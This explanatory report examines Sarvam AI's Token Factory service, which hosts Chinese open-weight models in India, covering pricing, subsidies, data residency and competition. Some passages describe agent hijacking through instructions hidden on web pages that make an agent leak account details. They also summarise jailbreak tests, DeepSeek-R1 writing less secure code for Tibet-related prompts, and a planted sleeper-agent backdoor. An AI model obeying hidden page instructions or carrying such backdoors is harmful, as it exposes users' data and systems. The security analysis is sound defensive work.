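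DeepSeek V4 Pro looks like poor value on any host. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) reports that V4.1 Flash beat the larger V4 Pro in DeepSeek's internal tests and in external tests. Since 14 September, DeepSeek has sent V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash and charged V4.1 Flash's lower price. Sarvam still sells V4 Pro, which costs about eight times as much as V4.1 Flash for the example request. Customers who have already built and tested a product on V4 Pro may have reason to stay with it, but new customers have little reason to choose it.

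### Tokens in Indian languages

Indian languages can need extra tokens because of how developers build tokenisers. Many tokenisers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte, and a character in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, takes three. To build the tokeniser, developers run a program that finds byte sequences that occur often in sample text and turns each one into a single token.

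The Hindi greeting नमस्ते (namaste) has six characters, counting the vowel sign and the mark that joins two consonants, and takes up 18 bytes. A tokeniser built from plenty of Hindi text might store it as one token, while one built from very little would split it into several and, in the worst case, into 18.

When Sarvam released Sarvam-1 in 2024, it reported that the model needed 1.4 to 2.1 tokens per word in the Indian languages it supported, while other multilingual models often needed four to eight. English took about 1.4. These self-reported figures show how large the gap can get, but it would be wrong to apply them to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or GLM-5.3. The models measured are now two years old, and newer tokenisers generally handle Indian scripts better.

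At list prices, the example request costs 1.6 times as much on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as on Sarvam 105B. Even if DeepSeek needed only twice as many tokens for the same Hindi text, the request would cost 3.2 times as much, and the answer would take longer to arrive.

The token count will matter more once the introductory prices end. If both models return to their earlier prices, Sarvam 105B will cost less for the example request only when DeepSeek uses at least 1.4 times as many tokens. If Sarvam extends the offer for DeepSeek alone, that figure rises to 2.6 times.

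Customers can measure the ratio themselves, because the API returns the number of prompt tokens with every answer. They can send the same few paragraphs to each model with a low limit on answer length, then subtract the count for a one-word prompt to remove the tokens the platform adds for formatting. This costs well under a rupee per model, which the free credit easily covers. They should use their own texts, since the ratio for formal Hindi may differ from that for Tamil or for Hindi typed in Latin letters. Sarvam AI publishes no list of supported languages for Qwen 3.8 27B, Clef or EmbeddingGemma 2 and tells customers to test their own languages, so they would also have to check the quality of those models' answers.

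## Where the service runs and who paid for the chips

Sarvam says Token Factory runs on GPU clusters in India. It has not disclosed which companies operate the clusters, which cities they are in, or how many GPUs they have and of what type. Its August job advert mentions Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, but in reference to the company's whole fleet.

### The clusters

More is known about the machines Sarvam used for training. Puri writes in *India Fuels Its AI Mission With NVIDIA* that the company trained its models on H100s through Nvidia's cloud partners. One of these was Yotta, an Indian company with campuses in Navi Mumbai and in Greater Noida, near Delhi. Yotta also rents out GPUs for inference, so it is an obvious candidate to host Token Factory, as is E2E Networks, another Indian cloud company that works with Nvidia. This is only a guess, because a company can train with one supplier and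 serve its customers from another.

Kumar describes the GPUs as "privately procured", which could mean that Sarvam bought them or rents them. If it rents them, another company's staff run the building and perhaps the machines, which matters to customers with sensitive data.

Sarvam's usage figures allow a rough estimate of how many GPUs the service uses. The company said at the launch that it already served over 450 billion tokens a day on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to the Bloomberg report in Business Standard. That averages about 5.2 million tokens a second. Each input token takes about 16 billion operations, two for each of the model's 8 billion active parameters. If every token were fresh input, the service would need about 83,000 trillion operations a second, or about 170 H100s running at half their top speed. Cached tokens need much less computing and output tokens need more GPU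 time, so the real number could be well below 170 or several times higher. For this one model, hundreds of GPUs seem more likely than thousands.

Sarvam is also involved in two much larger projects. Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) describes a 50-megawatt computing hub with the state of Odisha and a 20-megawatt data centre with Tamil Nadu and IIT Madras. An H100 needs roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the sites could power about 33,000 and 13,000 H100s respectively. Both were still plans or early projects in February 2026. Data centres of that size usually take longer than nine months to build, so Token Factory probably launched from somewhere else.

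### The subsidy

Critics asked whether Sarvam was using computing power subsidised for Indian models to sell Chinese ones. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan call such questions legitimate because a company that takes public support should answer for the technology it was expected to develop. They consider the government's policy a more important problem than Sarvam's conduct.

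The founders replied that the two activities use different hardware. Raghavan told Bloomberg that private money had paid for all of Token Factory's chips. Kumar wrote on X that Sarvam served the open-weight models "without any government support", according to webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026). He said Sarvam had used subsidised GPUs to train Sarvam 105B under a scheme that gave about 20 startups a 40 per cent discount.

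Rediff's *Sarvam AI Co-Founder Counters Social Media Scrutiny On Token Factory* (2026) reports that Kumar also stressed that the government paid this subsidy to the cloud providers, not to Sarvam. On this account, Sarvam received no cash from the subsidy to spend on Token Factory, but the subsidy was no smaller, because Sarvam still got the cheaper computing.

The published amounts differ. In February, the Press Information Bureau put the government's "financial and compute support" for Sarvam at ₹246.72 crore, or about $26 million (a crore is 10 million). Faisal reports a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore, about $10.5 million, for 4,096 H100s. The smaller figure is almost exactly 40 per cent of the larger one, which matches the discount Kumar described. So ₹246.72 crore is probably the full price of the GPU time, and ₹98.68 crore the government's share. If so, Sarvam paid the other ₹148 crore itself,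 and the official figure is two and a half times the actual subsidy.

Sarvam may give the government equity in return for the support. Free Press Journal reported that the government would receive its 1 to 2 per cent of the company through convertible instruments linked to the subsidised computing. These are claims that can later turn into shares. At the June valuation, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million, more than the discount. If the deal goes through, the subsidy will be closer to an investment than a gift, and the government will have a financial interest in Token Factory's success.

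### Has anyone confirmed the separation?

The closest thing to outside confirmation came on 25 November from S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, which is responsible for the IndiaAI Mission. He told reporters that the ministry saw no misuse of its support, but prefaced this with "Based on what Sarvam has told us". The webindia123 report does not mention an audit, so his statement shows only that the ministry accepts Sarvam's account.

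The timing supports Sarvam. Faisal reports that, according to the company, its subsidised access ended in March 2026, months before the beta. If so, those GPUs can't have been serving DeepSeek's models under the scheme in November. However, Krishnan said that the ministry was still supporting Sarvam's work on a trillion-parameter model. If that support includes GPUs, Sarvam has both subsidised and private machines and has to keep them separate. One of its job adverts describes software that moves GPUs between training and serving, which would be a problem only if some of those GPUs were subsidised. The contracts and usage records for both sets of GPUs would settle the question.

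Sarvam could have afforded separate hardware. It announced $309 million of new investment in 2026, and 500 H100s would cost $20 million even at $40,000 each, a high estimate that includes servers and networking. The company's account is therefore plausible but unproven.

Token Factory sells access to Sarvam 105B, a model whose training the government subsidised. This is hardly a misuse of the subsidy, because the government intended it to help Sarvam build such a model, and Krishnan argued that AI companies need a way to earn revenue. But the statement that there was no government support can only apply to the GPUs that serve the models, not to everything in the catalogue.

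### What changes when the model runs in India

Prompts to a DeepSeek model on Token Factory need not reach DeepSeek. The model's weights are files of numbers and cannot open a network connection. Only the software that runs them can, and Sarvam controls that software. Some developers publish code with their weights, which could in principle contact an outside server, but a host can inspect the code and block outgoing connections.

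Raghavan's argument for local hosting is that foreign companies benefit from Indians' data. Business Standard reported that in his Bengaluru speech, he said these companies train their models on the queries Indians send, which improves the models and attracts more users. He told Bloomberg that without local hosting, Indians would pay for the tokens and then "double-pay with their own data".

Raghavan mixes up where a company processes data and what it does with them. OpenAI, for example, has not trained on its API customers' data by default since 2023, and in 2025 it began offering business customers storage in India. An Indian host could train on its customers' prompts if its contracts allowed it. Raghavan's argument works best against free consumer chatbots and DeepSeek's own service. Under its 2025 privacy policy, DeepSeek stored users' data in China and could use them to improve its models.

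Krishnan said that government departments use open-weight models because this "ensures" that data do not leave the country. Open weights make it possible to keep data in India but do not ensure it, even when the GPUs are there. For example, a bank might build an agent on Token Factory that reads suppliers' websites. In an attack that security researchers call agent hijacking, an attacker hides an instruction on one of the pages, telling the agent to copy account details into a web address and open it. If the model follows the instruction and the bank's program does not check the tool call, the bank's software sends the details to the attacker.

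### Storage, logging and training

Sarvam AI makes privacy promises in two places, and one set is stricter than the other. Its *Trust Center*, a web page for customers' security teams, covers the whole company and was online before the November launch. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) are a legal agreement in force since 29 July.

| | Trust Center | Terms of Service |
|---|---|---|
| Location | India only for Indian deployments, with no transfer abroad unless the customer asks | Storage and processing in India, with possible transfer to other countries |
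| Storage | Adjustable retention period, with certified deletion when the contract ends | Sarvam may store content as needed to provide, maintain, secure and fix the service |
| Training | Sarvam never uses customer data to train models for other customers | The general licence does not mention training, but a separate licence covers AI services |
| Subcontractors | Microsoft's Azure for firewalls and monitoring | Unnamed service providers, possibly abroad |

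If the documents in a customer's contract conflict, a signed agreement with Sarvam takes precedence, followed by the terms for the particular product, including an addendum on data processing, and then the general terms. The order doesn't include the Trust Center, so a bank that needs its data to stay in India should have that written into a signed agreement.

Sarvam AI's *Privacy Policy* does not cover content that the company processes for business customers, and it refers those customers to their own agreements.

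The Trust Center's promise about training also needs clarifying, because Sarvam's job advert shows that it wants to use customers' requests to tune the draft models for speculative decoding. Tuning a draft model on one customer's prompts and then using it to speed up everyone's answers would be hard to reconcile with that promise. Sarvam may intend to use only data from customers who agree, or to tune a separate draft model for each large customer.

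Sarvam may collect diagnostic, performance and usage data from any product it labels as a beta to improve that product. Customers would need to ask whether this data includes the text of their prompts, whether Sarvam writes prompts to its ordinary logs, and how long after an answer it keeps the KV cache, which can reveal some of what the prompt contained.

Enterprise customers can hold their own encryption keys, which Sarvam says prevents even its own staff from seeing stored data. This encryption does not normally protect a prompt while the model is answering it, because the model has to work on unencrypted tokens.

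Microsoft's role also complicates the claim that everything stays under Indian control. Azure has data centres in India, but Microsoft is an American company, and the 2018 CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data that such companies hold abroad. A customer worried about foreign access would want to know whether Token Factory uses different firewalls and monitoring from the rest of Sarvam, and whether Microsoft ever holds readable prompts.

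### What Indian law requires

India's main privacy law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, allows companies to transfer personal data abroad except where the government restricts it. Most companies are therefore not legally required to use a model hosted in India.

The act places the main responsibility on the company that decides why and how to use the data. That company can hire another to process the data under a contract but remains responsible for what happens. Under Sarvam AI's terms, the business customer is the company that decides and Sarvam is the processor. An insurer that sends policyholders' medical histories to Token Factory would therefore still be responsible if Sarvam mishandled them.

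Under rules the government published in November 2025, most of these duties were to take effect in May 2027. Sarvam describes its compliance as "in progress". It has two common security certifications, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II. Both mean that outside auditors have examined its security controls, but neither establishes where a particular prompt goes.

Payment companies face stricter rules. Since 2018, the Reserve Bank of India has required them to store their payment data only in India. They may process a payment abroad, but must delete the foreign copy of the data within a day. A company that uses a model to look for fraud in its transactions can avoid creating a foreign copy by choosing a host in India, provided the host does not send the data abroad.

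The government may also ask critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to give priority to Indian models and avoid foreign companies' most advanced systems, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). Sarvam 105B could satisfy both a rule about where data is located and a preference for Indian models, while DeepSeek run in India would satisfy only the first.

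### What stays in the model

Wherever it runs, a model keeps its political slant, its security weaknesses and any behaviour its developer has hidden in it. Tests of earlier DeepSeek models show why this matters.

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. When the researchers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. In tests of agent hijacking, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow the attacker's instructions. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading claims favoured by the Chinese government as the American models did.

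The centre belongs to a government competing with China in AI, and it compared DeepSeek mostly with leading closed models. An Indian customer choosing between DeepSeek and Gemma on Token Factory would need a different comparison. Still, the gaps are too large to dismiss for those reasons.

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found that 19 per cent of the software it asked DeepSeek-R1 to write had serious security flaws. The share rose to 27 per cent when the prompt mentioned that the software was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so the increase came from the model and not from a filter on DeepSeek's servers. The company thought it was more likely an accident of training than deliberate sabotage.

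Neither evaluation covered a version that Sarvam serves. As of 24 November, Sarvam listed only two DeepSeek models, V4.1 Flash 1017 and V4 Pro. DeepSeek may have fixed the old problems in its newer models or introduced others, and the results are not direct evidence about models from Z.AI, Moonshot AI or Alibaba. The results are a reason to test the current versions, ideally through Sarvam's API, since a host's settings can change how a model behaves.

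Testing can't rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. A tester who didn't know the trigger could run thousands of prompts without finding it. In 2024, researchers led by Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a developer could plant a backdoor, but it isn't evidence that any Chinese company has done so.

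Customers can limit the damage without finding its cause by scanning code before running it, restricting which web addresses an agent may open, and requiring a person to approve payments. These precautions also make sense for American and Indian models, though Sarvam knows more about its own model because it chose the training data.

### Imported chips and the C-DAC agreement

Hosting models locally protects customers from one kind of foreign pressure. A foreign company that sells access through an API can cut off a customer overnight. DeepSeek can't disable weights that Sarvam has already downloaded, although it could stop publishing new ones.

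The hardware leaves India more exposed. Nvidia designs the GPUs in the United States, has most of them made in Taiwan and must comply with American export controls. In January 2025, the US government announced limits on how many advanced chips many countries, including India, could import. It dropped the limits that May, before they took effect. If the US imposed similar limits, Sarvam's existing GPUs would keep working, but the company might struggle to replace them or add more. The Indian company Netweb manufactures some Nvidia systems in India, according to Puri, but the GPUs inside are still Nvidia's.

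Sarvam hopes to reduce this dependence through an agreement with C-DAC, a research organisation under the IT ministry that builds India's PARAM supercomputers. Sarvam says in *Sarvam and C-DAC come together to build India’s sovereign AI stack* that its models and applications will run on C-DAC's Rudra hardware, starting with government and other strategic customers. The two also plan to develop and demonstrate products together, and to extend the agreement to more of Sarvam's products over time.

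So far, they have announced a signed memorandum of understanding and plans. The announcement describes no working system, gives no number of machines or delivery date, and does not mention Token Factory. Raghavan says that running on C-DAC's machines would close the "last gap" and produce a system that is Indian "from silicon to application".

C-DAC designed the Rudra servers in India, but the PARAM Rudra supercomputers that opened in 2024 use Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. If Sarvam gets similar machines, it will still depend on American companies for the chips that run its models.

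## Why Sarvam sells other companies' models, and the reaction to it

Hosting DeepSeek and GLM is a new line of business for Sarvam. The company became known for its Indian-language software, and most of the products on its price list are still for speech, translation and documents.

### Sarvam's other products

Developers buy these products through the same API and with the same credits as Token Factory. As of 25 November, Sarvam AI offered speech synthesis in 11 Indian languages, speech recognition in 12 and translation across 23. As of 26 November, Sarvam AI's *Pricing, Credits & Rate Limits* listed prices of ₹2 to translate 1,000 characters, ₹0.50 to turn a scanned page into structured text, and ₹40 to dub a minute of video into one other language.

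Larger customers buy finished agents. SBI Life Insurance is introducing Samvaad, Sarvam's voice agent platform, for 80 million customers and 350,000 distributors, according to *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). Another product, Work Agents, carries out office processes and can run in the customer's own data centre, even one with no connection to outside networks. Here too, customers can use another company's model. Indus Cowork is an assistant for office workers that searches company data, drafts presentations and prepares scheduled reports.

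The government is also a customer. The Aadhaar authority runs Sarvam's models on its own servers, and A Junior VC argues that such work is hard for a competitor to take over because a new supplier would have to earn the same trust and fit into the same systems. On 27 October, Sarvam announced a framework, though not yet an order, for adopting AI in the army, navy and air force with the Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff, which coordinates the three services.

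Dhruvaraj reports that Sarvam's revenue grew from ₹1.5 crore in the financial year ending March 2025 to ₹45.1 crore (about $4.8 million) the year after. The company's $1.5 billion valuation is more than 300 times its revenue in that later year.

Sarvam almost certainly made a large loss in that second year. Its share of the cost of GPU time under the IndiaAI Mission was probably about ₹148 crore, more than three times its revenue, even before staff costs. Nearly all of that cost fell in the same year, because the government selected the company in April 2025 and the subsidised access ended in March 2026. Investors have covered such losses with close to $349 million since 2023.

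According to Sarvam's usage figures, its speech models were transcribing more than 500,000 hours of audio a month in August. That would bring in about ₹18 crore a year at list price, though large customers presumably pay less.

Some of the other figures conflict. In September Kumar said Sarvam served 400 million API calls a day, according to Business Standard's *India will lead in AI adoption, scale over next decade* (2026). That is 40 times the 10 million a day Dhruvaraj had reported two weeks earlier. Somebody may have confused days with months, since 10 million calls a day is 300 million a month.

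### Can token sales pay for new models?

Kumar explained Token Factory in a Bloomberg interview that Business Standard carried, saying that building models takes a lot of capital and selling tokens brings in revenue to sustain the business. According to webindia123, he also wrote on X that India consumes a few trillion tokens a day and imports most of them. If so, the 450 billion tokens a day that Sarvam serves on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash could be a tenth or more of the country's consumption, a large share for a service that had only just left beta.

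How much money those tokens bring in depends on how many are cached. Suppose 90 per cent are cached input, 9 per cent fresh input and 1 per cent output. This mix is an assumption, chosen because agents resend long conversations at every turn. At the list prices of late November, a day's revenue would be:

- cached input: 405 billion tokens at ₹0.25 per million = ₹0.10 million
- fresh input: 40.5 billion tokens at ₹14 per million = ₹0.57 million
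- output: 4.5 billion tokens at ₹55 per million = ₹0.25 million

The total is about ₹0.92 million a day, or $9,700. Over a year that comes to ₹33 crore, about three quarters of Sarvam's entire revenue in the year to March 2026. Other mixes give very different results:

| Cached input | Fresh input | Output | Revenue per day | Revenue per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4% | 1% | ₹0.61 million | ₹22 crore |
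| 90% | 9% | 1% | ₹0.92 million | ₹33 crore |
| 80% | 18% | 2% | ₹1.72 million | ₹63 crore |
| 50% | 45% | 5% | ₹4.13 million | ₹151 crore |

Long agent jobs would fall near the top of the table, and short, unrelated questions near the bottom or below the last row. Revenue also depends on prices. At the DeepSeek rates Sarvam charged before its November cut, the traffic in the second row would have brought in ₹1.69 million a day.

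These calculations assume that every token is sold at list price, but Sarvam hasn't said what share of the tokens is paid for. The ₹100 free credit for new accounts can't explain much of the traffic. It buys about 49 million tokens with the 90 per cent mix, so about 9,000 new customers would have to use all their credit every day to account for the 450 billion. But Sarvam also gives selected startups six to twelve months of API credits, and it may offer large customers discounts. It could also be using DeepSeek in its own products or to prepare training data for its own models. Such tokens would count towards the 450 billion but earn little or nothing.

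The running cost is also unknown, but it can be roughly compared with the revenue. At $2.50 an hour for each GPU, $9,700 a day would rent about 160 H100s. The assumed mix produces 52,000 output tokens a second. At 80 tokens a second for each answer, the service would be generating about 650 answers at once, or roughly four per GPU. A well-run engine can handle many more, so the revenue could cover the GPU rental. Staff, spare capacity for busy hours and discounts would reduce what is left.

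Whatever is left would pay for very little training. The computing needed to train a model grows with its active parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from 2025, had 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so it needed about four times as much computing as Sarvam 105B. If most of the ₹247 crore of GPU time under the IndiaAI Mission went into Sarvam 105B, training a model like Kimi K2 would cost about ₹1,000 crore, or a little over $100 million. That estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Even so, at ₹33 crore a year, sales of DeepSeek tokens would take about 30 years to cover that, before deducting the cost of serving them.

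More customers would not raise revenue enough at these prices. To earn ₹1,000 crore a year from the same mix, Sarvam would have to serve more than 13 trillion DeepSeek tokens a day, several times what Kumar says all of India uses. More expensive models offer better prospects. GLM-5.3 brings in about 16 times as much revenue per token on the same mix, though it also costs more to run.

Kumar is therefore right that token sales can support the business, but for now investors and the government pay for the models. The traffic may help most when Sarvam next raises money. The company was reportedly in talks at a $3 billion valuation a month before the launch, and hundreds of billions of tokens a day look better to investors than $4.8 million in revenue.

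### The case against Sarvam

Sarvam had already faced criticism similar to what Bloomberg reported on 19 November. When it released Sarvam-M in May 2025, critics found that the model was built on a French one and dismissed it as a wrapper. Users downloaded Sarvam-M only 334 times in its first two days. Sarvam responded by training Sarvam 105B from scratch. Nine months after announcing Sarvam 105B, the company was selling the Chinese models it was supposed to compete with.

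*Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes disappointment that the company meant to be India's answer to American and Chinese AI filled most of its catalogue with Chinese models. It also repeats the complaint that public money subsidises the GPUs, which the founders deny.

The criticism is stronger when it leaves out the subsidy. A company that builds a product on DeepSeek adapts its prompts, tests and tools to that model, and the longer it does so, the less attractive a later move to an Indian model becomes. Sarvam encourages customers to build on Chinese models by selling DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at an introductory price and recommending GLM-5.3 for coding and agents. A bank has little reason to wait for an Indian model if India's best-known model builder tells it that a Chinese one reasons best.

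Raghavan had made much the same argument in his speech on 17 November. Business Standard reported that he compared India's exchange of data for intelligence to its colonial trade a century ago, when it exported cotton and imported cloth.

Token Factory addresses only part of that complaint. Indian companies' prompts stay in the country if Sarvam handles the data as it promises. Most of the money stays too, because open weights are free to download, though some still goes to Nvidia. But the models are still imported, and DeepSeek, Z.AI and Moonshot AI decide what their next models can do and whether to publish them.

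### The replies

"We haven't changed our motto," Kumar told Bloomberg, adding that Sarvam would keep building models for India. Raghavan pointed to the privately funded chips and local data storage. A few days later, Kumar replied on X. According to Rediff's summary, he said Token Factory is meant to let Indian companies get cheap, fast access to open-weight models without sending their data abroad.

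These replies address money and data more than dependence on foreign developers. The best defence on dependence is that many Indian companies would use Chinese models anyway. If they already buy DeepSeek from an American host, moving to Sarvam removes their dependence on that host without making India more dependent on DeepSeek. Sarvam's migration guides are clearly aimed at such customers. But a low price, a familiar Indian supplier and data storage in India will also attract companies that had avoided Chinese models. Nobody outside Sarvam knows how large each group is.

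Bordoloi defends Token Factory as a pragmatic way to keep Sarvam in business while it works on harder research. He says a startup that fails because it put ideology first helps nobody. He also argues that India shouldn't copy OpenAI or DeepSeek, because the race is too expensive and too crowded for newcomers. These two arguments are hard to reconcile, because if the second is right, Sarvam should keep the hosting business and drop the trillion-parameter model that hosting is supposed to help pay for.

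Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan blame government policy more than Sarvam. They cite an analysis by the news site ThePrint of subsidies for computing power up to 8 October, which found that companies building large models received 83 per cent of the ₹12.75 billion committed, while researchers and students received 0.8 per cent. Some researchers received only ₹18. The two writers want many more kinds of company in the industry, including inference providers, so they do not object to a service like Token Factory in itself.

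Krishnan of the IT ministry gave the government's answer on 25 November. He described the commercial service as separate from the work the ministry supports, and said that several other startups had come to the ministry with similar offerings. He added that government departments already use services that combine several models. *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026), an article in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, called this a "clean chit", the Indian term for an official exoneration, and asked in its headline why there was still an uproar.

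Krishnan addressed only whether Sarvam had misused the support it received, not the policy question of whether a national champion should promote its rivals. The ministry is also not a neutral judge of that question, since it chose Sarvam and the government may soon own a small part of the company.

### Why buy from Sarvam?

Any company with enough GPUs can host the same open weights, and several Indian companies already sell inference. At least two of them also use the name "Token Factory". Yotta calls its Shakti Studio "an AI Token Factory" and charges by the token or by the minute of GPU time, according to Shaastra, a magazine published by IIT Madras. Yotta has also supplied Sarvam with GPUs for training, so one of Sarvam's suppliers is now a competitor. Neysa, another Indian cloud company, told The Interview World about its own shared inference service, also called Token Factory.

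Business Standard also connects two other Indian names, E2E Networks and IndieRouter, with the story. E2E rents out GPUs and sells access to models that run on them. BharatRouter, which is in beta, sends requests to various hosts and lets customers restrict them to routes within India. Routers like this could be awkward for Sarvam because a customer who uses one may not care which company runs the model, and the router can send each request to the cheapest host.

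An Indian location helps Sarvam only against foreign competitors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also have data centres in India, but they are American companies. Business Standard reported that in September Kumar called for token factories and data centres that are not subject to the US Patriot Act, though the CLOUD Act is the more relevant law here. Sarvam can offer customers a non-American host, but so can Yotta and Neysa.

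Being closer to users in India gives Sarvam a small speed advantage. A message from Mumbai to the United States and back takes roughly a fifth of a second, compared with a few hundredths of a second within India. The difference matters for a voice agent that has to start speaking within a second, but nobody would notice it in a long answer that takes 25 seconds to write.

The models' developers get new versions first, but this advantage doesn't last long. DeepSeek released the 1017 version of V4.1 Flash on 17 October, and Sarvam was selling it within five weeks. Sarvam also lets customers use models from several developers with one key and one rupee balance.

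Speech is probably Sarvam's best argument for selling other companies' models. Sarvam sells every part of a voice agent, and the language model accounts for only about ₹0.01 of the ₹1.40 that a minute of conversation costs. A customer who comes for cheap DeepSeek tokens and stays to build voice agents would be worth far more to Sarvam than one who buys only tokens. Competitors can download DeepSeek's weights, but to compete for voice customers they would have to match Sarvam's speech models in a dozen Indian languages.

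Security could be another way to stand out. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan report that criminal marketplaces now sell prompts and answers taken from inference providers for around $1,000 a terabyte. The files can include access keys for software projects and the network addresses of banks' core systems. India has no mature security standard for inference providers, so customers have to trust what a host says about how it handles their data. A host that let outsiders verify its practices would offer something that competitors can't match with cheap GPUs. Sarvam's existing certificates are a start, but they don't provide that verification.

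The largest competitors don't sell open-weight hosting as their main business. Dhruvaraj quotes figures from the research company Sensor Tower that put ChatGPT at 330 million monthly users in India in May and Gemini at 229 million. Indians spent about ₹113 crore on the ChatGPT app between April and June. At the 90 per cent mix, Sarvam's DeepSeek traffic would bring in about ₹8 crore a quarter.

### What hosting does to Sarvam's own models

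DeepSeek probably already handles far more text on Sarvam's servers than Sarvam 105B does. At the launch, Sarvam published a count of 450 billion tokens a day for DeepSeek. The 10 million API calls a day that Sarvam reported in the summer would have had to average 45,000 tokens each to reach that total, and many of those calls were for speech or translation. Use of Sarvam 105B may have grown since then, especially after the November upgrade and price cut, but it would have had to grow enormously to match DeepSeek's.

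The two kinds of model also use the same chips. Dhruvaraj reports that Sarvam has access to about 2,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and wants 10,000. If DeepSeek takes up a few hundred GPUs, that is a noticeable but manageable share of what Sarvam has now. But if traffic grew tenfold before the new chips arrived, Sarvam would have to choose between serving paying customers and training its own models.

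However, hosting other companies' models gives Sarvam experience that can help it serve its own. Something similar happened when customers sent its document service far more pages than expected. Sarvam rebuilt parts of its serving system and cut the price from ₹1.50 to ₹0.50 a page, as Free Press Journal's *Sarvam AI slashes Vision API pricing by 67%* reports. The company attributed the cut to greater efficiency, not competition. Work on routing, caching and batching for DeepSeek can likewise carry over to Sarvam 105B, although each model needs some separate tuning.

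That experience will be useful if the trillion-parameter model arrives. In July, Kumar promised it within six months, which means by the end of January 2027. According to Kanchwala, he told developers that it would compete in coding, cybersecurity, simulation and scientific research. Devendra Singh Chaplot, formerly of Mistral, is advising Sarvam on the model. In November, Raghavan mentioned biomolecules and 3D printing as further uses, and Krishnan confirmed that the government is still supporting the project.

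The new model's price is still unclear. According to Kanchwala's headline, it will be five times cheaper than global rivals, but the figures in the article are for the upgraded Sarvam 105B, which Sarvam priced at $0.80 per million tokens, against $4.50 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini.

Token Factory would give the new model customers from its first day, since anyone with a key could try it by changing one line of code. But those customers could compare it just as easily with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Sarvam now recommends GLM-5.3 for coding. Some of them might otherwise have chosen an Indian model because it came from the Indian supplier they already used, but Token Factory lets them get a Chinese model from that supplier too.

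Defence could be different. Business Standard reported that the government might ask critical sectors to prefer Indian models. If it does, Sarvam's own models would face no competition there from the Chinese models in its catalogue. The armed forces framework has already given the company a way to enter the defence market.
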